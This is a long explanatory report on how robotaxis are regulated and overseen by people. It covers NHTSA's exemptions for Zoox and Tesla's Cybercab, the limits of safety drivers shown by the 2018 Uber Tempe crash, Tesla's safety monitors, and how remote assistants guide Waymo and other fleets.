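NHTSA and Zoox settled the matter in August 2025 without agreeing on who was right. NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption and closed the investigation. According to its closing document, Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicle met all the standards. Zoox could carry the public but could not charge fares without the commercial exemption.

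### What NHTSA allowed Zoox to do

NHTSA announced that exemption on 30 July 2026. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and waives parts of eight standards covering windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, glazing and two aspects of occupant protection (NHTSA, 2026). None of the eight covers steering, although most headlines were about the missing steering wheel.

The decision was mainly about the vehicle, and much less about how well it drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as writing that it had no performance requirements for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and no authority to demand a higher level of safety from one when deciding on an exemption. NHTSA could ask whether the Zoox vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said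 in a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management (2026) that the vehicle's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle.

NHTSA dealt with the driving through conditions. In NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, the agency makes the exemption subject to "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the ADS matures. Several of the conditions concern remote staff and supervision:

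- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
- Zoox may not run the vehicles in bad weather and must publish maps of where they operate.
- It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and send monthly figures on events such as the ADS disengaging or a vehicle leaving its lane.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and can order every vehicle to stop operating if it sees an imminent danger.

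The last of these is a power to give an order, which Zoox would have to carry out, though Baker Donelson calls it a "kill switch".

NHTSA (2025) had set more detailed conditions for remote staff in the demonstration exemption, a letter of August 2025 that expired a year later. Whenever the vehicles were running, a trained remote assistant had to be on duty, attentive and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox could use remote driving only to recover or reposition a vehicle, or for other brief work in the field. Field staff had to be ready to travel to any vehicle and have a means of taking control and moving it to safety. The ADS or a remote assistant had to be able to sound the horn.

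Together, those conditions required Zoox's staff to make up for the missing controls. A remote assistant could order a stop, and a field crew could clear the road, but neither could take over the car as a safety driver does when a crash is imminent.

The letter also required Zoox to report any vehicle that sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without outside help. Each month the company had to list every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds, with the time and place. Those records would help a regulator spot a common-cause failure.

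The letter barred the vehicles from operating in heavy smoke, although it allowed for conditions that they met unexpectedly. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, according to the recall report Zoox (2026) filed on 16 July. The company updated the software on all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect such smoke. A ban like this has little effect if the ADS does not recognise smoke and nobody on board can stop the car. NHTSA granted the commercial exemption two weeks after Zoox filed the report.

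### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla chose the first option and certified the Cybercab itself. The car began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA announced an inquiry the next day. The inquiry covers about 1,000 vehicles, although Tesla had put only a small number into service, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that 45 were on the Texas register at the time.

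NHTSA calls the inquiry an audit query, which does not mean it has found a violation. The agency will examine the technical data and process Tesla used, and especially whether Tesla treated some standards as inapplicable to a car with no driver. In a document quoted by WardsAuto, NHTSA noted that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". That wording leaves open whether a joystick on a touchscreen could count as a control.

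The Zoox decision helps Tesla's case in one way. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive who now helps run a research firm, told Axios that NHTSA had put on record that an ADS's driving is not central to meeting the standards. Tesla therefore does not have to prove how well the Cybercab drives to certify it. But the decision also hurts Tesla's case, because Zoox would not have needed an exemption from eight of the standards if they did not apply to cars without drivers.

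Zoox's conditions come with its exemption. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, Tesla will not be subject to an exemption's annual limit of 2,500 vehicles or its requirements to keep remote assistants available and send monthly reports. NHTSA could still order recalls and require crash reports, and states could add rules of their own.

If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could apply for an exemption, as Zoox did. Until July 2026, a commercial exemption could not cover vehicles a maker had already built. NHTSA changed that rule on the day it announced the Zoox decision (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*), so the Cybercabs Tesla has already made could now qualify.

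The inquiry was apparently still open at the start of December 2026. In its announcement, NHTSA set no deadline and did not ask Tesla to take the cars off the road. Tesla has since extended the Cybercab service to Dallas.

### The brake-pedal rule

A change in the standards could make the dispute irrelevant before NHTSA decides it. In June 2026 the agency proposed a rule that would let robotaxis operate without brake pedals. ABC News reported that the proposal was still pending on 30 July. It is part of a larger revision of the standards for gear selection, wipers, mirrors, lighting and other equipment. NHTSA expects that makers may no longer need individual exemptions once the revision is complete.

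According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla and the Trump administration want the same result but may disagree about how fast to get there. When it opened the inquiry, NHTSA said that it hoped to finish the changes in the coming months and that the existing standards would remain in force until then.

### Are the controls worth keeping?

Morrison, who supports removing the wheel and pedals, told the Associated Press that the people who wrote the standards decades ago could not imagine a car that drove itself, and that such a car does not really need a steering wheel, wipers or side mirrors. Controls within reach of passengers could also be dangerous, because a child could turn the wheel or a frightened adult could brake hard in fast traffic while the ADS was driving correctly.

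That danger is a good reason to keep passengers away from the controls, but not to remove the controls altogether. The Cybercab's locked joystick shows that a maker can fit a manual control and reserve it for emergency crews. A better version would work without a network connection, for instance with a physical key that police and fire services carry. Someone could steal or copy the key, so companies would have to accept some risk of misuse so that a road could be cleared during an outage.

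Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the American campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, criticized the evidence behind Zoox's application. He said the company had offered "lots of promises" but no data showing that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. NHTSA's finding concerned the vehicle's equipment rather than its driving, so Kurdock could be right about the missing data even if NHTSA applied the law correctly. The agency said it had no performance requirements for judging the vehicle's driving.

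Zoox published its safety method in August, after it received the exemption. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports the company's claim that 3 million miles of driving gave it high confidence in its predictions, but cautions that the method is Zoox's own and not an independent certification. Waymo's crash figures cover about 90 times that distance, which is still too short for a firm comparison of deaths.

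NHTSA plans to set performance standards for the driving itself. Morrison expects the first by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The research group meant to supply the data has three years of funding, which would last until about mid-2029. If NHTSA keeps to its timetable for the equipment rules, companies will be able to build cars without brake pedals at least two years before any federal standard covers how well those cars drive.

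## Can a person in the car keep it safe?

Companies usually start with an employee in the car and remove that person once they judge the automated driving system (ADS) ready. The employee can prevent a crash in the few seconds before it happens or move the car if it gets stuck. People are much better at moving a stuck car than at preventing a crash.

### Where the person sits

A safety driver sits behind the wheel with working controls. In 2018 Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board) is an independent American agency that investigates accidents. A safety driver who is already watching the road can begin to brake or steer about a second after seeing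 a hazard. At 44 mph a car covers about 20 metres in that second, and Uber's test car needed roughly another 21 metres to stop under full braking. Within ten seconds, a safety driver can stop the car, steer around an obstacle, or start driving a stuck car out of the way without anyone's help.

A monitor sits outside the driver's seat and can stop the car but cannot reach a wheel or pedals. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* describes how Tesla put its monitors in the front passenger seat when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An alert monitor can press the stop control within a second, but cannot steer away from a hazard. The car normally stops within ten seconds, perhaps in a traffic lane. If it has ordinary controls, the monitor can then move to the driver's seat and drive it away.

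Staff in a following car can do almost nothing in the first second. The robotaxi blocks part of their view, and they cannot reach its brakes. A radio link might let them order a stop, but BGR reported in *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* that nobody had officially confirmed the purpose of the cars seen following Tesla's robotaxis. Within ten seconds, the staff can pull up behind a stranded robotaxi and shield it from approaching traffic. A minute or two later, one of them can be in its driver's seat.

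### Why it is hard to watch a machine that works

As an ADS improves, its safety driver has less and less to do. Suppose a car would crash once every 50,000 miles without a person's help and averages 20 mph in city traffic. The safety driver would wait 2,500 hours on average, more than a year of full-time work, for the few seconds when their attention mattered. On all the other days, a distracted safety driver would get the same result as an attentive one.

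Researchers call the resulting loss of attention automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults, so doing other tasks at the same time seems to account for many of the misses.

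A driver who is watching the road may still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers on a track. Each supervised a very reliable self-driving car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers who had received reminders or explicit warnings about the system's limits hit the object. Many were looking at it but expected the car to respond.

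Drivers who have stopped watching the road need longer to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator, some of them reading, to take over at 70 mph. The 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and in the longest of those times a car at that speed travels about 800 metres. The slowest drivers could probably have been quicker in an emergency. But the car told them when to take over, whereas a safety driver often has to notice the danger unaided.

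None of these participants were professional safety drivers, whose training should help them do better. But the experimenters arranged for something to go wrong within the session, while a safety driver may wait months for a problem to occur.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen to a trained professional. At about 10 p.m., one of its modified Volvos struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras.

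The ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, with several changes in between. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The ADS did not calculate that the car was going to hit her until 1.2 seconds before impact.

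The ADS then held off braking for one second. Uber programmed this pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. The system did not warn her when the pause began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the ADS sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

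Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own system active, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before, when the car was less than 20 metres from the woman and too close to stop. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time.

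She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. She had completed three weeks of training and had travelled the route 73 times with the ADS driving. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance a few months earlier.

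The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's supervision. A camera in the car recorded her, but investigators found no sign that anyone at the company had reviewed the recordings before the crash. Managers made few spot checks, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The checks still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone policy in about ten months. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. More frequent checks would probably have caught others.

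About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars. That employee had recorded unusual events on a laptop, a job Uber then gave to the safety driver, who had to look away from the road to use a tablet. The change created the kind of divided attention that had hurt performance in the 1993 experiment. It also left no colleague in the car to notice if the driver was using a phone.

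When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited each to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. If the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. Uber also let the ADS brake hard even when this would only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. This may be the most important change, because the car no longer depended entirely on a person to brake in an emergency.

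### Tesla's monitors and following cars in Texas

Tesla has used all three arrangements in Austin. It began with monitors in the passenger seat, although Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a monitor was behind the wheel in two of the early crashes. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began removing monitors from its robotaxis. The Drive (2026) reported that a passenger's video showed other cars following the ones with no one in the front seats. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without anyone on board to supervise, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

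The monitors probably prevented some crashes, but Tesla has not published how many. In one case that became public, a robotaxi nearly had an accident in July 2025 when it drove towards an oncoming train. Fortune (2025) quoted Elias Martinez, who hosts a community tracker of Tesla's driving software, as saying the incident proved monitors were still necessary.

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly all the cars had monitors then. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because Tesla must report even small bumps. After Tesla stopped redacting its reports, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) found that other drivers caused most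 of the crashes, often by running into the back or side of the robotaxi. A monitor with a stop control can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Two other crashes are harder to excuse. In July 2025 and January 2026, monitors asked for help and a remote employee took over driving. One car climbed a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. If Engadget is right that the monitors were behind the wheel, they could reach the brake pedal and had several seconds to press it. They may have assumed the remote driver could see the obstacle.

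The best public count of crashes without monitors comes from a critic of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without them in federal data up to September 2026. The cars without monitors had covered nearly 2 million miles, so they crashed about once every 80,000 miles, which looks better than the earlier rate with monitors.

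This comparison doesn't show that monitors make no difference, because Tesla's software changed between the two periods and the company had good reason to remove monitors first where the cars performed best. The two mileage figures may also count different kinds of trips. A fair test would run the same software on the same streets with and without monitors, and record each time a monitor stepped in.

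There is even less evidence about the following cars. The first crash without a monitor in Motorhead's count happened in May, so there may have been no such crashes while the following cars were in regular use. But few robotaxis were running without monitors then, and Tesla has not disclosed how long it used the following cars.

Most of the crashes have been minor. Across all 43 robotaxi reports, the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Tesla reports that its cars drove 3.1 million miles without staff on board and injured nobody, and estimates that human drivers would have caused about nine injury crashes over that distance. But Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) notes that Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the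 first contact. Tesla left out a case in which a collision threw an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and an occupant of the SUV went to hospital.

In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but, as Kothari notes, did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. To reach that total without staff on board, the fleet would have had to drive more than twice as far each day as it did in late October. The figure therefore cannot yet show how safe the cars are without monitors.

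### Should the law require someone on board?

Campaigners have pressed hardest for a person in heavy lorries. California's legislature twice passed bills to require a trained person in automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The state's April 2026 rules allow companies to run heavy lorries with nobody on board after a set amount of testing, according to the California State Assembly. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed a similar requirement for automated vehicles, including robotaxis.

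A lorry's weight is one good reason to keep a person in it, because a loaded lorry takes longer to stop than a car and does far more damage. Lorry drivers also check the load and the tyres, and they set out warning triangles after a breakdown. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that federal regulators have now exempted driverless lorries from the triangle rule if they carry warning beacons on the cab. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, objected to "relaxing safety standards" for an industry that resists transparency. His members have jobs at stake, as do the unions that backed the Californian bills, but this does not make the concern about breakdowns less valid.

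The best argument for keeping a person in a robotaxi is that they can move the car if an outage like the one in Wuhan stops it. With a safety driver in every car there, most of the fleet could have left the road within minutes, even if the network had stayed down. The driver doesn't need to have stayed alert, since someone who has been daydreaming can still drive a stopped car to the kerb.

The main objection is cost. If a monitor costs $25 an hour and a robotaxi completes two trips an hour, the monitor adds $12.50 to each trip. Having a person on board would also remove much of the benefit of a driverless vehicle. In a Cybercab, the monitor would take one of the two seats. American lorry drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest, while a driverless lorry can continue through the night. The developer Aurora hopes to have 30,000 driverless lorries on American roads by 2030,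 but a rule requiring a driver in each would remove most of the reason to buy one.

Higher fares would also cause extra injuries by pushing some of Waymo's passengers back into cars driven by people. The requirement would have to prevent enough crashes to make up for those injuries, and the vigilance research gives little reason to expect that from one person watching a reliable system for hours.

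### When a person on board is worth having

The case for a safety driver is strongest in early testing, when the ADS still makes frequent mistakes. The driver then has to step in often enough to stay alert, and each intervention shows the engineers something they need to fix. California now requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one. For heavy lorries it requires 500,000 miles, at least 100,000 of them in the state, and then another 500,000 without a driver before commercial use.

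For cars, 50,000 miles is too short to tell a good system from a poor one by its crashes. Tesla estimates that an average human driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles. At that rate, the driver would have about an 80% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a collision. A driver who collided three times as often would still have about an even chance.

An automated driving system can have a dangerous flaw even after many trips on the same route. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, or more than half a million miles if most of those trips were full laps. Safety drivers regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, but the system was not designed to account for them.

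A regulator would therefore learn more from records of when safety drivers took over than from mileage. California used to collect a yearly report of these takeovers, but in April 2026 it narrowed the requirement to takeovers where a system had failed. The ADS in Tempe reported no failure on the night of the crash. If the safety driver had looked up and braked in time, a rule like this might not have required Uber to report the takeover.

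A safety driver is also worth having when a company moves onto a new type of road, because a good record on city streets is little evidence of safety on highways. Tesla seems to accept this. Its robotaxis mostly stay on slower roads, and it had a test driver on board when it tested the Cybercab on a highway in Philadelphia, where the car was in a collision at 53 mph. A safety driver could also have helped with Waymo's trouble in freeway construction zones, since cones and warning signs are usually visible several seconds before a car reaches them.

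Some failures leave much less time. In October 2021 the ADS in a Pony.ai test car with nobody at the wheel shut down because of a rounding error, and the car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. California later let the company resume testing, but only with a safety driver. A driver with their hands already near the wheel might have prevented the crash, but most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator would have taken over too late.

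Once a service has a long, good record on the roads it uses, a person on board is mainly useful for moving the car when it gets stuck. One employee waiting nearby could do that for several cars, if the cars do not all stop at once.

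## What can a remote assistant do for a car that still drives itself?

An employee at a desk can help a car hundreds of miles away and then help another, so remote help costs much less than putting a person in every car. In remote assistance, the employee gives only information or advice, and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. Companies had disclosed little about this work when Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent questions to seven of them in February 2026. Their replies are the fullest public account of it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the lorry developer Aurora, likens the assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers.

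### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery lorry stopped in its lane, on a street with a solid centre line. The ADS detects the lorry but cannot determine whether it is parked or queuing, and the car would have to cross the line to get past. The car slows or stops, and the ADS sends a request for help.

The request typically contains a view of the scene and a question or a proposed plan. Waymo's software sends it to an available assistant the company has certified for that type of request. A Waymo spokesperson said the assistants generally answer multiple-choice questions, according to Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026). Zoox also shows its assistants what the ADS intends to do next.

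The assistant can answer the question, approve the plan or suggest another path. Motional's letter gives the example of a blocked pick-up area, where the assistant might propose two lane changes in a row so the car can go around the blockage.

The ADS then checks the reply against what its sensors detect at that moment. In a 2024 Waymo video, a car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter its path. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Once a Waymo car is on its way, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car.

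Waymo says its remote assistants reply to a request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The automated driving system (ADS) resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers, for example when a lorry in the car's way drives off. The ADS also sends requests when it could have continued without help, and some requests have nothing to do with the road, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.

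If nobody replies, the car has to handle the situation by itself. An Aurora lorry would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. If the remote assistant's advice does not solve the problem, Motional leaves the car stopped and may send someone to it.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that an assistant can help only after the car has stopped, and that the stop may hold up traffic. They add that an assistant cannot guide a car for miles along a road with missing lane markings. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. The claim that the car must stop first may be too strong for Waymo, whose automated driving system keeps making driving decisions while it waits, but it fits Motional, whose cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly when an assistant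 helps them.

### Where the human input enters

Shi and colleagues divide the work of an ADS into three stages. In the "sense" stage, it locates the car, identifies the objects around it and predicts how they will move. In the "plan" stage, it chooses an action such as waiting or overtaking, then a path and a speed. In the "act" stage, it turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. A remote assistant gives input only to the "sense" or "plan" stage, because a person whose input goes straight into "act" is driving the car.

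In the lorry example, the answer "it is parked" feeds into the "sense" stage, and a suggested path around the lorry feeds into the "plan" stage. In both cases the ADS works out the steering and braking. Whether the help counts as assistance doesn't depend on the assistant's equipment. An assistant could even turn a steering wheel to show how they would get past an object, and this would be assistance if the car treated the movement as information about the object.

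Waymo's Event Response Team, a group of senior assistants in the United States, can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a fast lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used this tool outside training. The tool is harder to classify than Waymo's others because a fixed steering angle looks more like a command than advice, and Waymo did not explain how far the ADS could alter it.

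The stage also affects how well the ADS can check what a person tells it. The ADS can compare a suggested path with the objects it has detected and reject a path that leads into a wall. But an answer at the "sense" stage changes the information the ADS uses for such checks. If an assistant wrongly identifies an obstacle as a shadow, the ADS may no longer avoid it.

Shi and colleagues warn of this danger when advice leads a car outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. The ADS may then ignore an object it has detected, and it can no longer avoid collisions reliably. They conclude that the assistant must keep watching the car while it is outside the ODD. Waymo's assistants, by contrast, return to the pool once the car proceeds.

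### Mistakes that produce no request

An assistant can correct a mistake only if something draws their attention to it. At Waymo, the ADS normally does this by sending a request. Tesla's passengers can also ask for help, but its remote staff cannot connect to a car whenever they like. Shi and colleagues also allow for an assistant who is monitoring a car to step in unasked after noticing a defect.

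Waymo's assistants do not monitor cars in this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) cites this fact to reject a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. The comparison does fail for that reason, but it is hardly reassuring that no assistant is following the car's trip.

An ADS that misreads a scene with high confidence therefore doesn't request help. If it classifies a closed lane as open, for example, the car drives in. Engineers can make the ADS send requests more readily, but this creates more work for remote assistants. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 unusual scenes and would misread ten of them. If the cars request help in the 50 least certain scenes, those might include eight of the ten. Requests in the 200 least certain scenes might include nine, but assistants would have four times as many requests to handle. Neither setting would catch the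 tenth mistake, because the ADS makes it with full confidence.

Some mistakes also leave too little time for a remote assistant to help. Waymo told Markey that it does not design its requests for assistance to help with collision avoidance, and a crash near a school in Santa Monica shows why. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that an assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Both actions were useful, but the assistant could not have prevented the collision.

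Even a stopped car can need help sooner than a remote assistant provides it. In early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Waymo had said that only its Event Response Team could move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

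### When the assistant is wrong

The best-documented case of wrong advice happened in Austin shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026 and is described in a preliminary NTSB report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

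The ADS then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. There was no crash.

The ADS behaved correctly until it followed a person's dangerous advice, though all seven companies later assured Markey that their systems would ignore such advice. It probably followed the advice because the answer entered at the "sense" stage. The ADS had requested help because it could not read the signals with confidence, so it had no firm observation of its own to overrule the reply with.

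When the NTSB published this account in March, it had not determined why the assistant answered "No". Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

An earlier case is less well documented. Brad Templeton reported in Forbes in March 2024 that a Waymo in San Francisco had run a red light that January because a remote employee wrongly told it to proceed. A moped rider fell while reacting to the car but did not hit it.

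Remote assistants may not have contributed to Waymo's other failures around school buses. The federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, according to its file *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo declined.

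Waymo recalled 3,067 cars that December for a software update. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The January case in Austin is one of those later incidents. An update that makes the ADS stop and contact a remote assistant will not prevent a violation if the assistant gives the wrong answer.

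Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. Markey asked the companies to list every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, which do not cover near misses. Only Motional said it had had no such cases.

The companies check their assistants' work. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into training simulations. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including a visit of several days to one of its centres, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. The audit is evidence of sound procedures, but it does not show how often the assistants answer correctly.

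Waymo and Motional both measure how long assistants take to handle a request. A quick reply keeps traffic moving, but an assistant under pressure to be quick may not take a second look at a bus. Companies can limit this risk by judging assistants' speed only on routine requests.

In its letter, Waymo presents the ADS as a way to eliminate human errors such as distraction, fatigue and impairment. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that self-driving cars replace human errors in operation with human errors in coding. Remote assistance also keeps some of the errors in operation, which the companies acknowledge by banning phones from the assistants' desks and testing for drugs. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts.

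### What the companies told Senator Markey

The day after Markey sent his letters, he questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. Peña acknowledged that people help the cars through difficult situations and that some of these people work in the Philippines. He could not say how many. Two weeks later Waymo wrote that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, and that about half of its assistants were in the Philippines.

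The table combines the companies' letters with later answers from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The delays are one-way transmission times in milliseconds (ms) and exclude the time an assistant needs to look and decide.

| Company | Where assistants work | Driving licence | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed |
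| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, for at least three years | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US | At worst 333 ms |

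Training also varies by company. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility starts with a "bootcamp" of several days and simulations, then moves trainees to real vehicles, at first away from public roads. Waymo trains its assistants on recordings of real events and tests them separately on each type of request. Only Tesla told Markey that its remote staff may also drive a car directly, as a last resort.

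All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its ADS, since most requests resolve on their own. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, calling it a trade secret.

Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, after its automated driving system got better at changing lanes and avoiding such obstacles. The drop suggests real progress with obstacles, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so it is unclear whether its cars need less help overall.

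Markey's office concluded that the companies were setting their own safety thresholds without a federal standard. In March, Markey urged NHTSA to investigate and announced he was working on a bill to regulate assistants' location, delays and qualifications and require reports from the companies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

### Does it matter if the assistant is abroad?

Politicians of both parties objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. Markey called it "completely unacceptable", and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the transportation secretary to investigate, citing concerns about road safety and national security (Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026)). But Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, criticised the "gotcha" reaction to the hearing and the assumption that Waymo had admitted something shameful (Miller (2026)).

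Delay is a weak objection to using overseas assistants. By Waymo's figures, sending a picture to the Philippines and an answer back takes about 0.5 seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds for an American centre. That difference is small in an exchange that takes several seconds. Markey's report cites research that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A pedestrian can step into the road while the assistant is thinking, wherever the assistant is, so the ADS has to check the scene again before the car moves.

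Licences are a better reason for concern, because an overseas assistant may have to interpret an American road rule that does not exist in their own country. Waymo trains its overseas staff on local road rules, requires good English and retrains all its assistants every six months. California now has its own licence rules for assistants. But a licensed assistant can still give a wrong answer. Markey's office asked whether the assistant in the Austin case had an American licence and whether delay had played a part. The NTSB had already reported that the assistant was in Michigan, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the Waymo drove past. Five other drivers, who presumably had licences, also passed the bus.

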